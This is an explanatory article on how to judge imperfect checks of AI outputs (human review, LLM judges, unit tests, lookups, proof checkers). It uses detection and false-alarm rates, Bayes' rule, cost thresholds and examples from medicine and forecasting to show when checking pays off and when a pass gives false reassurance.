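# The value of imperfect checks on AI outputs

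## Checking an AI answer as a test that can be wrong

Some of the answers, programs and reports that language models produce are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a correct one. People therefore check answers by reading them over, asking a second model, running tests or looking something up. A check is any procedure that examines an answer before someone uses it and either flags it ("something is wrong") or passes it ("nothing found").

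Almost every check passes some wrong answers and flags some correct ones. It can still be useful, just as an imperfect medical screening test can be. Its usefulness depends on how often the answers are wrong, how many of the wrong ones it flags, how many correct ones it flags by mistake, how much harm errors cause, and how much time or money checking takes.

### What a check takes in and what it returns

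The most familiar check on an AI's draft is a person reading it. The reader compares the draft with the question and with what they know or look up, then either corrects something or leaves it alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, treats this as a detection task. A candidate receives a text that mixes unsupported statements with true ones. Correcting an unsupported statement counts as a hit, and changing a true one counts as a false alarm.

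A second language model can do the reading instead. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave the checking model a problem and a proposed answer, but no answer key. The model reasoned in writing and ended with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers call a model in this role a verifier or a large language model (LLM) judge.

The usual check for a computer program is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They detect only the errors that those inputs trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that when researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. But added tests can also reject correct programs. On another problem set, MBPP,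 some programs passed the original tests and failed the extended ones, and inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong.

A database lookup is an even narrower check. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied one error, citing a technical standard that a newer standard has replaced. The lookup takes the cited document and a date, searches a list of replacements, and flags the citation if it finds an entry. With a complete list, it caught all 48 outdated citations in the study. With half the entries deleted, it caught only the 24 whose entries remained. It raised no false alarms with the complete list, and deleting entries could not add any.

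Formal proof checkers such as Lean come closest to being infallible. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem somebody meant to solve. For example, a theorem with contradictory assumptions can have a valid proof, but it is vacuous because its assumptions can never all be true. One audit of five benchmarks in their survey reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, and these included both vacuous and unprovable statements.

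Before counting a checker's mistakes, one has to decide what counts as a mistake. Passing a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning is a mistake only if the user needed the reasoning. Similarly, a checker may flag a flawed answer without finding the flaw. Shah and colleagues therefore credited a model judge with catching an outdated citation only when it gave the replacement as its reason.

### Two kinds of mistake, counted

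The error rate, q, is the share of AI answers that are wrong before any check. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, so the miss rate is 1 − d. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct answers that the check flags.

In an example with figures invented for easy arithmetic, 1,000 answers have an error rate of 10%, and a check has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The check flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

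| | Flag | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The 30 wrong answers that pass become escaped errors once someone uses them.

Reading along the rows gives back d and f. Reading down the columns gives two numbers that matter more to the user, who can see whether an answer was flagged but not whether it is wrong. Of the 115 flags, 70 are right, so the precision of flags is 61%. Of the 885 passed answers, 30 are wrong, a residual error rate of 3.4%. About two in five flags are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, and 5% of the correct answers is 45 false alarms.

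Describing a check takes both d and f, because a checker that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia entry by Wixted (2026), illustrates this with a memory test. Someone who studies 25 faces and then answers "yes, I saw this one" to all 25 scores 100%, but might not remember any of them. The only way to find out is to add new faces to the test. Shah and colleagues used the same safeguard in their study of citations. They paired each answer containing an outdated citation with an identical answer to a question about an earlier date, when the citation was still good. In their pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever date the question was about, so it would have looked excellent if they had counted only detections.

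The same imbalance appears in less obvious cases. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Most of the valid solutions they did not accept got an explicit "fail" rather than no verdict, so the problem was mainly false alarms.

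### Bayes' rule through the counts

Getting from the rows of the table to its columns is what Bayes' rule does. It combines how common errors are with how the check behaves on wrong and on correct answers:

precision of flags = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f) = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.045) ≈ 61%

residual error rate = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855) ≈ 3.4%

Multiply every term by 1,000 and the counts in the table come back.

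The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. The check flags 70% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 14, to 14 to 9. If the AI improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, the same check still multiplies the odds by 14, but they start at 1 to 49 and rise to 14 to 49, so only 22% of flagged answers are wrong.

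That calculation assumes that d and f stay the same when the AI changes, and they may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a model verifier whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. Both rates depend on the answers being checked as well as on the check, so using rates measured elsewhere is a guess.

It is easy to confuse a test's miss rate with the chance that a negative result is wrong. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter on medical diagnosis, gives the example of a urine test that detects 80% of urinary infections in babies. Doctors often reason that a baby who tests negative therefore still has a 20% chance of infection. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 15%, the actual chance is about 14% in a group where 40% of the babies are infected (80 out of 590 negatives) and about 0.5% where 2% are (4 out of 837). In the running example,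 the same mistake would mean reading a 30% miss rate as a 30% chance that a passed answer is wrong, which is nearly nine times too high.

Stating the problem in counts helps people avoid this. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer with 24 experienced physicians. They were told how common colon cancer was (0.3%) and a screening test's detection rate (50%) and false-alarm rate (3%), then asked how likely cancer was after a positive result. The right answer is about 5%, but theirs ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians got the same facts as numbers of patients, and 16 of them answered correctly. Across more studies, counts still help a lot, but most people get the problem wrong even with them. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies that found about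 24% correct answers with counts and 4% with probabilities.

### Why accuracy is a poor summary

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can make a useful check look worse than no check. In the running example, the check's accuracy is (70 + 855) / 1,000, or 92.5%, while passing every answer without looking at it would score 90%. At an error rate of 2%, passing everything is 98% accurate but detects no wrong answers. The check with d = 70% and f = 5% would be only 94.5% accurate there, even though it would catch 14 of the 20 wrong answers, with 49 false alarms.

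Weather forecasters had this argument in 1884, as *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes. Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported that 96.6% of his 2,803 tornado forecasts were right. G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley's forecasts still had some value, because he correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms in the 2,752 cases without one. Overall accuracy didn't reflect this because tornadoes were so rare.

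Two tests with the same accuracy can miss very different numbers of cases. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, compared two hypothetical tests on 1,200 patients, 200 of them ill. Test A detected 140 of the ill patients and raised 100 false alarms. Test B detected 80 and raised 40. Each made 160 mistakes, so both were 87% accurate, but Test B missed 120 ill patients and Test A missed 60. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, found a real case at Meta, where two LLM judges screened 1,000 responses containing 83 violations. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, and the one with 85% accuracy missed 20.

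Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of d and 1 − f. A checker that passes everything scores 50% on it, whatever the error rate. Balanced accuracy ranks checkers exactly as the difference d − f does, a measure that the philosopher C. S. Peirce had already proposed in reply to Finley, whose forecasts scored 0.52 on it. Balanced accuracy is clearly better than accuracy for comparing checkers, but it gives one percentage point of detection the same weight as one point of false alarms. In the running example, a point of detection is one more error caught per thousand answers, and a point of false alarms is nine more needless flags. Whether catching one error is worth nine needless flags depends on the consequences of each, so it seems better to keep the two rates separate.

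### Origins, and a trap in the vocabulary

The framework is much older than language models. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* traces the framework's graphs to radar work around the Second World War, when the task was to tell real objects from false blips. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe how signal detection theory took shape in the early 1950s, first for electronic signals and then in psychology. Its main idea is that an observer's ability to tell two states of the world apart is separate from how readily the observer reports one of them. Medicine adopted the approach in the 1970s. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test's value lies in its ability to detect patients with the disease and to exclude those without it. Doctors call the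 first ability sensitivity (d) and the second specificity (1 − f).

In medicine, a "positive" result means the test found something wrong, so a false positive is a false alarm. Papers on AI verifiers often use "positive" to mean that the checker accepted an answer, which makes a false positive a wrong answer that was accepted.

| Outcome | If "positive" means "error found" | If "positive" means "answer accepted" |
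|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, flag | True positive | True negative |
| Wrong answer, pass | False negative | False positive |
| Correct answer, flag | False positive | False negative |
| Correct answer, pass | True negative | True positive |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) follow the right-hand column when they write of false positives among programs that pass unit tests. Lu and colleagues use the same convention, as do Gupta and Joshi. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also takes "correct" as the positive class, so its sensitivity is 1 − f and its specificity is d. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, follows the medical usage instead, so a false positive there is a checker's objection to sound mathematics.

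The term "false alarm" is also ambiguous. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "false alarm rate" for how often people accept wrong advice from an AI after first disagreeing with it. Meteorologists use "false alarm ratio" for the share of warnings that no event followed. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives a ratio of 72% for Finley's tornado warnings. His false-alarm rate f, the share of cases without a tornado in which he had forecast one, was 2.6%.

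It helps to find out which answers a published rate counts and out of what total. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average false positive rate of 71.0% for models checking their own answers about medical images. This means the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, so their detection rate was 29%. A doctor might misread the 71% as a rate of false alarms.

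## When a partial check is worth its cost

A check with good detection and false-alarm rates can still waste time. Whether it saves time also depends on the time lost by using a wrong answer (L), the time needed to handle a flagged answer (r), and the time needed to run the check (c). In the running example, L = 100 minutes, r = 10 minutes, and c = 2 minutes. Handling a flagged answer means investigating or redoing it, and we assume for now that this always produces a correct answer.

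### The net value of a check

Without the check, a user who accepts all 1,000 answers would lose 10,000 minutes to the 100 that are wrong. With the check, the user still loses 3,000 minutes to the 30 wrong answers it misses. Handling the 115 flags takes 1,150 minutes, and running the check takes 2,000. The total is 6,150 minutes, so the check saves 3,850 minutes, or 3.85 per answer.

In symbols, the net value per answer is

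V = qd(L − r) − (1 − q)fr − c = 6.3 − 0.45 − 2 = 3.85

A share qd of all answers are wrong and get flagged. Each would have lost 100 minutes but now takes 10, which saves L − r = 90. A share (1 − q)f are correct but get flagged anyway, and each wastes r. Checking takes time c for every answer. Missed errors don't appear in the formula because they lose L with or without the check. Two in five flags are false alarms, but they waste little time here because handling one takes a tenth of the time that a wrong answer loses.

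The first two terms date from 1884, when Peirce defined the average profit from tornado forecasts as the gain from correct predictions minus the loss from false ones (Böttcher and Felder, 2025, *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*). Finley's forecasts included 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, so they were profitable if the gain from a correct warning was more than about 2.6 times the loss from a false one.

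L, the loss from a wrong answer, is usually the hardest of these numbers to know. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) suggests leaving L unspecified and reporting the value at which the decision changes. In the running example, that value is 45 minutes. If the loss would be smaller, the user should skip the check.

The formula also leaves out the cost of producing the answer, because the user has already paid it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checking AI-written misinformation, found that some cheap models write an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI agent costs over 20 cents. That ratio matters little when deciding whether to check. Twenty cents is cheap if believing a false article would cost the reader ten dollars.

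### The two thresholds

The user has another option, which is to discard every AI answer unread and redo the task for 10 minutes each. Without a check, using everything costs qL per answer and redoing everything costs r, so the two tie at q = r/L, or 10%. Adding the check gives three strategies, whose average costs in minutes per answer are:

| Error rate | Use unchecked | Check | Redo everything |
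|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| 15% | 15.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 30.0 | 13.5 | 10.0 |

Checking is cheapest only in the middle rows. Setting V to zero gives the error rate below which the user should skip the check and use the answer:

q = (c + fr) / (d(L − r) + fr) = 2.5 / 63.5 ≈ 3.9%

The other boundary comes from comparing the check with redoing everything. Each correct answer that passes saves a redo. Each wrong answer that passes costs L where a redo would have cost r. The check therefore saves

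(1 − q)(1 − f)r − q(1 − d)(L − r) − c

minutes per answer, which falls to zero at

q = ((1 − f)r − c) / ((1 − f)r + (1 − d)(L − r)) = 7.5 / 36.5 ≈ 20.5%

Above 20.5%, the user should discard the answers without checking them.

This is the threshold approach that *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient, test first, or do neither. Below a "testing" threshold for the probability of disease, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Redoing an answer corresponds to treatment. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the algebra step by step, and its results match the two formulas above if the loss is L − r for failing to treat a sick patient and r for treating a healthy one.

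Böttcher and Felder also show that a test is worth most where the two options without a test tie. The running example sits exactly at that point, so 3.85 minutes is the most this check can be worth at any error rate. At the tie, the net value simplifies to

(d − f) × r(1 − r/L) − c = 0.65 × 9 − 2 = 3.85

This gives a quick way to rule out bad checks. With these figures, a two-minute check can be worth doing only if d − f, Peirce's measure of skill, is above 0.22. A check that takes as long as redoing the answer is never worth doing, because r is multiplied by two numbers that are at most 1.

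Higher stakes favor checking only up to a point. At an error rate of 10%, this check saves time if a wrong answer wastes between 45 and about 228 minutes. Above that, redoing every answer takes less time on average than checking, because 3% of answers are wrong and slip through the check. If an error wastes 1,000 minutes, checking takes about 33 minutes per answer, including the time lost to missed errors, while redoing the work takes 10. When errors are that serious, redoing the work is better than checking it, unless a much better check is available.

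### The ceiling on what a check can be worth

A perfect check that took no time would save q(L − r), or 9 minutes per answer, for a user who would otherwise use every answer. An imperfect check can save at most d times as much, because the only positive term in its value is qd(L − r). False alarms and time spent checking can only reduce that value. With d = 70%, the most it can save is 6.3 minutes. If the check took no time, its value would rise from 3.85 to 5.85 minutes, and removing the false alarms as well would raise it to 6.3. Any further gain would have to come from catching more errors.

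The ceiling is different for a user who would otherwise redo everything. That user gains from a check only by keeping correct answers, so a perfect check would save (1 − q)r. An imperfect check passes only a share 1 − f of the correct answers, so its gross value (its value before subtracting c) is at most (1 − f)(1 − q)r. At an error rate of 15%, a perfect check would save 8.5 minutes, and the low false-alarm rate keeps the ceiling close to that, at about 8.1. But the wrong answers that pass lose the user 4.05 minutes on average, which leaves a gross value of about 4, or half the ceiling.

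Professionals deciding whether to use AI at all are in this second position, because they would otherwise do the whole job themselves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, estimates the savings for an expert who tries the model, reviews the output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if nothing works. The tasks take experts about seven hours on average. OpenAI announced that models could do them roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the paper's figure for GPT-5, a 2025 model, is a speed-up of only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. Lijo calculates that the review time alone would cap the speed-up at 3.6 times, even if every output were good. These estimates also assume that the expert's review is perfect, so they don't account for bad work that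 the expert accepts.

An imperfect test can be worth far less than a perfect one. Soares, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing the Value of Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests in Health Technology Assessment*, consider a hypothetical disease that 60% of patients have. They measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by health. Without a test, the best policy is to treat everyone. A perfect, free test would add 0.24 QALYs per patient, but their imperfect test adds only 0.026, about a ninth as much. One reason is that the imperfect test is worth using only when between 8% and 63% of patients have the disease, and 60% is close to the upper end. They also point out that no test is worth using if it costs more than the value of a perfect test.

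### Why a result that changes nothing has no value

*Deciding when to test* (2014), a textbook chapter, opens with advice from a poster in an emergency department not to do a test if you would do the same thing after either result. The chapter adds that the expected benefit of changing the decision must also exceed the risk of the test.

*DECIDE-Lab* (2026), a framework for choosing laboratory tests, includes a short proof of the first point. Suppose the same action is best before the test and after every possible result. The action's expected outcome without the test equals the average of its expected outcomes after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. The test therefore adds nothing, and any cost makes it a net loss.

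The same is true of a check that takes no time to run. Suppose the check in the running example is instant and only 0.5% of answers are wrong. A flag then raises the chance of an error to about 6.6%. Using a flagged answer loses 6.6 minutes on average and handling it takes 10, so a sensible user ignores the flag. If 30% of answers are wrong instead, about 12% of those that pass are still wrong. Using one loses 12 minutes on average, so the user should redo it despite the pass.

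If the check takes no time (c = 0), the two threshold formulas give error rates of 0.8% and 26%. Outside that range the check has no value, because following it would be worse than ignoring it. If the check takes two minutes, the range narrows to the 3.9% to 20.5% found above. A perfect check that also took two minutes would be worthwhile from 2.2% to 80%. The check's imperfections therefore matter most when the AI is often wrong, because many errors then remain among the answers that pass.

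A check can be useful for more than the answer being checked. Someone might check a sample of an AI's answers to learn how often it is wrong, then decide whether to keep using it. This too is useful only if a bad result would change what they do.

### When the repair can fail

So far, handling a flag has always produced a correct answer. Suppose instead that a redo succeeds with probability ρ. A wrong answer that gets flagged would have cost L. It now costs r plus a (1 − ρ) chance of losing L anyway, so the flag saves ρL − r. False alarms do more harm than before, because the user throws away a correct answer and may replace it with a wrong one:

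V = qd(ρL − r) − (1 − q)f(r + (1 − ρ)L) − c

With ρ = 0.9, the check's value is 5.6 − 0.9 − 2 = 2.7 minutes, down from 3.85. The check becomes worthless when ρ falls to about two-thirds. If the user investigates flagged answers and always keeps the correct ones, each false alarm takes only r, and the value at ρ = 0.9 is 3.15 minutes. Looking at the original answer before starting again is therefore worthwhile.

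Unreliable repair also makes redoing everything less attractive, since that now comes to 20 minutes per answer, including the failures. The range in which checking is the best option therefore moves up to between 5.3% and 39.5%. Someone whose own work often goes wrong has less reason to throw away AI answers unchecked, even though each flag helps them less.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates the use of AI in SNAP, the US food assistance program. The AI reads case files before the state pays benefits, then flags possible mistakes for a human reviewer. The simulation models detection and repair separately, assuming that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the files and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors they look at. The system therefore fixes 64% of the visible errors and none of the errors that leave no trace in the file,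 such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

Under these assumptions, review guided only by a statistical model of which cases are risky costs about seven times as much as review that combines risk scores with AI flags. This is partly because a flag points to a specific problem, so the simulation allows 5 minutes to review one, compared with 10 minutes to search one category of a case with only a 50% chance of success. The combined approach remained cheaper across a wide range of assumptions. But nobody has measured how well an AI would flag these problems, so the result is only a reason to try the approach.

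### Doing the task, delegating it, or delegating and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and who chooses how much effort to put into verifying the AI's work. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. When the worker catches an error, they redo the task themselves and succeed as often as they normally would. The worker never mistakes correct AI work for an error in this model.

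In the symbols above, checking in this model is worth qd(ρL − r) − c, where L is how much better success is than failure for the worker, r is the cost of doing the task by hand, and ρ is the worker's own success rate. This is the imperfect-repair formula with f = 0, except that the worker can raise d by accepting a higher c.

Their main theorem is that the worker always does best by doing everything by hand, delegating everything unchecked, or delegating everything and checking it. Delegating only some of the tasks never beats both extremes, because the worker's expected payoff is a straight line in the share of tasks delegated, so it is highest at one of the ends. A tiny change in costs or skill can therefore switch a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

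In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Delegating without checking therefore loses the worker an average of 1.4 units but saves the effort of doing the task. A worker who is bad at catching AI errors will do the task by hand if it takes 1.3 units of effort, but will delegate it unchecked if it takes 1.5.

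At the switching point, the worker is indifferent between the two options, so the jump hardly affects them, but it can matter a great deal to their employer. In the same example, the employer values success 26 units more than failure and bears only 30% of the worker's costs. When the task takes 1.5 units of effort, delegating it leaves the worker 0.1 units better off and the employer 2.15 units worse off. The work gets worse even though the worker is behaving rationally and has judged the AI correctly.

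Getting better at checking can also slightly lower a worker's success rate. With the paper's figures, a worker for whom the task takes one unit of effort does it by hand if their best level of checking would catch 34% of the AI's errors, but delegates and checks if it would catch 36%. Switching to delegation lowers the success rate from 75% to about 74.5%, though a little more improvement in checking raises it above 75%. Huang and colleagues find a similar danger in better AI, which can lead workers who are poor at checking to delegate when they shouldn't.

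The abruptness depends on the straight line, however. When the authors add a cost that rises faster and faster as a worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch becomes smoother. A real workplace also has easy and hard tasks, which would switch at different times, so an employer might see a gradual drift toward unchecked work even if the decision on each task is all or nothing.

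The evidence connecting the model to real work is thin. The paper applies it to one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases, where success means matching expert labels for all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. From these rates the paper infers that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, and the model implies that this clinician should work without the AI. But the clinician with the AI's help succeeded in only one more case than the AI alone (15 versus 14), so the 9% estimate rests on a single case. The exercise can only illustrate how to fit the model, which is how the paper presents it.

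### How well the assumptions hold up

#### Knowing the error rate

The user needs to know q to apply either threshold. A user who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% skips the check and loses 3.85 minutes per answer. A user who makes the opposite mistake checks needlessly and loses about 1.9 minutes per answer.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer responds to a wrong estimate of the drafter's error rate. The reviewer checked drafts that each contained nine figures from company filings, and its instructions stated the costs of checking and of errors. When told the true error rate, it checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing, switching near the rate at which checking breaks even. Lijo's theory had predicted that checking would increase gradually with the error rate. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures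 per draft, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the drafts instead of none. The experiment shows that a capable checker can fail just because someone gave it the wrong error rate, but it used a single model with explicit costs, so it isn't evidence about how people behave.

Showing that an AI is good enough to leave unchecked requires many checks. By the standard calculation that Lijo uses, an auditor needs to see about 75 answers in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.9%. The audit has to be thorough, because 75 passes from a check that misses 30% of errors would be weaker evidence.

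A single error rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, one model was right 92.7% of the time overall but only 31.9% of the time on reconciliation, which means determining whether a statement's figures agree and how large any discrepancy is. With the costs and rates of the running example, the overall error rate of 7.3% would make it worth checking every output. At the 68% error rate on reconciliation, the user is better off doing those tasks themselves and saving the two minutes.

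A separate error probability for each answer would be better still. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system with an automatic score that estimates the chance that an answer is correct, and a second check, which takes more resources and which they treat as always right. The best rule again has two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the second check for those in between.

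For confidence scores to help people decide which answers to check, they have to be calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. They also have to differ from one answer to another. If every answer's score is the AI's average accuracy, the scores are calibrated but give no reason to check one answer over another.

#### Fixed rates and fixed costs

In the formula, d stays at 70% as q falls, but people tend to miss rare things, so d may fall too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have very serious consequences, argues from research on human inspectors that verifying output can take more effort as AI gets more accurate. In the running example, at an error rate of 5%, the check gains about 0.7 minutes per answer if it still catches 70% of errors, but loses about 0.7 minutes if it catches only 40%. That drop would raise the lower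 threshold from 3.9% to 6.8%.

Keeping a checker alert may also cost more over time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who are paid only for the accuracy of the work they submit. As the AI improves, submitting its output unchecked earns nearly as much as checking it carefully. The paper proves that the payment needed to keep people making any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. An employer could avoid this by paying for something other than accuracy, but the result still means that c can't be taken as fixed while q falls.

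Sometimes the user can also choose how strict the check is. The threshold approach then recommends too little testing if it treats d and f as fixed. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows this for medicine.

#### Costs that don't add up

Multiplying the number of escaped errors by L assumes that each error does the same harm however many others there are. Errors in US states' SNAP payments will be an exception. From October 2027, as Chohlas-Wood explains, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. A check that lowers the rate from 6.1% to 5.9% could spare a state that payment. The same improvement would save a state at 5% nothing in penalties, though more households would still get the right amount.

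A reviewer with eight hours can run 240 two-minute checks. If 1,000 answers are waiting, a positive V isn't enough to justify checking a particular one, because checking another may be worth more. The reviewer should start with the answers where a check saves the most per minute.

#### Errors of different sizes

The formula also uses the same time loss and the same chance of detection for every error. Suppose that half the wrong answers waste 20 minutes each and half waste 180, so the average is still 100. A check that catches all the 20-minute errors and 40% of the 180-minute errors has a detection rate of 70%, but it is worth only 1.45 minutes per answer. A check that catches all the 180-minute errors and 40% of the 20-minute errors has the same detection rate and is worth 6.25 minutes per answer.

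A proofreader who catches every misspelled name may have no way to notice that a sales forecast uses the wrong year's data. Before relying on a check's published detection rate, a user should find out which errors the rate covers and whether the check tends to miss the serious ones.

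## What a passed check shows, and when it reassures falsely

A pass makes an error less likely, but often by less than people assume. False reassurance means that someone is more confident after a pass than the remaining risk of error justifies, or takes more risk because of the pass. This can happen when the user treats a pass as proof, when the check covers only some kinds of error, or when the pass leads people to raise the stakes or drop a better check.

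### How far a pass moves the odds

In the running example, 100 answers are wrong and 900 are correct, so the odds of an error are 1 to 9. The check passes a share 1 − d of the wrong answers and a share 1 − f of the correct ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f):

odds after a pass = q/(1 − q) × (1 − d)/(1 − f) = 1/9 × 0.30/0.95 ≈ 1/28.5

These odds correspond to the residual error rate of 3.4% from the first section.

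A flag from this check multiplies the odds of an error by 14, while a pass only divides them by about 3.2. A pass can never divide the odds by more than 1/(1 − d), where 1 − d is the miss rate, however few false alarms the check raises. Removing all the false alarms would only lower the error rate among passed outputs from 3.4% to 3.2%.

With the false-alarm rate kept at 5%, the residual error rate depends on the detection rate as follows:

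| Detection rate | Factor | Residual rate if 10% of answers are wrong | Residual rate if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 9.5% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 3.4% | 11.9% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Passing a weak check makes an answer only slightly more likely to be correct. The models in Jin and colleagues' study of medical images detected only 29% of their own wrong answers. With an initial error rate of 10%, 7.3% of the answers that passed would still be wrong, even if the models never flagged a correct answer.

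Passing a check is evidence that an answer is correct only if the check flags wrong answers more often than correct ones. A checker that flags half of all answers at random catches half of the errors, but it also flags half of the correct answers. A pass then multiplies the odds of error by 0.5/0.5 = 1, so an answer that passes is as likely to be wrong as it was before the check.

The right-hand column shows that a pass also means little unless you know roughly how often the AI was wrong to begin with. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time on a task, an answer that has passed the 70% check is more likely to be wrong than an unchecked answer in the running example. Reducing the residual error rate to 1% requires a detection rate of about 91% if 10% of answers are wrong, and about 98% if 30% are.

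### Reading a pass as proof

Someone who treats a pass as proof believes that the residual error rate is zero. This mistake is harmless if it doesn't change what they do. In the running example, the residual error rate is actually 3.4%, but redoing an answer only becomes better than using it at 10%, so they would use the answer either way. If 30% of the AI's answers are wrong, however, redoing an answer that passed is better than using it, and the mistake wastes 1.9 minutes on average.

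People also have to judge how good their own checking is. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four math problems, ranging from 20% of 150 to maximizing profit under several constraints. Participants reported whether they had used ChatGPT, whether they thought the solution was correct, and whether they could prove it.

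In the last wave, 94% of those who answered the question thought the solution to the hardest problem was correct, up from 64% in the first wave, and 80% said they could prove it, up from 67%. Accuracy did not improve. Half of the answers were right in the first wave, and 11 of the 23 submitted (48%) were right in the last. (One of the paper's summary tables gives 13% for the last wave, which contradicts the paper's own counts.)

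But for difficult problems in general, the share of survey participants who thought they could check a solution rose from 86% to 91% and then fell to 68%, even though daily AI use had risen from 52% to 96%.

These results are weak evidence of false reassurance. The fall from 86% to 68% is about four people, the participants changed between waves, and there was no control group. The questions about the solution to each problem were meant for people who had used ChatGPT, but the accuracy figure covers everyone who submitted an answer, so the two may describe different groups. More importantly, no participant saw the result of a check, so the study can't show how a pass affects people's confidence. It does give some reason to doubt people who say they can verify an answer.

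*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied an AI system for literature reviews that had mandatory checkpoints for human review. Even so, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. They reported this after a short trial, and the figure doesn't show whether participants let errors through.

### Errors the check cannot detect

Suppose 70 of the 100 wrong answers in the running example contain arithmetic mistakes, and the other 30 rely on an outdated source. The check detects all the arithmetic mistakes and none of the outdated sources. Its detection rate is still 70%, and the residual error rate is still 3.4%, but every remaining error comes from an outdated source.

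An answer that passes the check is slightly more likely to have an outdated source than an unchecked answer. Before the check, 30 of 1,000 answers had this problem, or 3.0%. Afterwards, 30 of the 885 passed answers have it, or 3.4%, because the check removed other answers but none of these. A pass should not reassure someone who is mainly worried about outdated sources.

The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. If half of the wrong answers in the next batch rely on outdated sources, the same check detects only 50% of them, and the residual error rate rises to 5.5%. The user may have no way to notice the increase.

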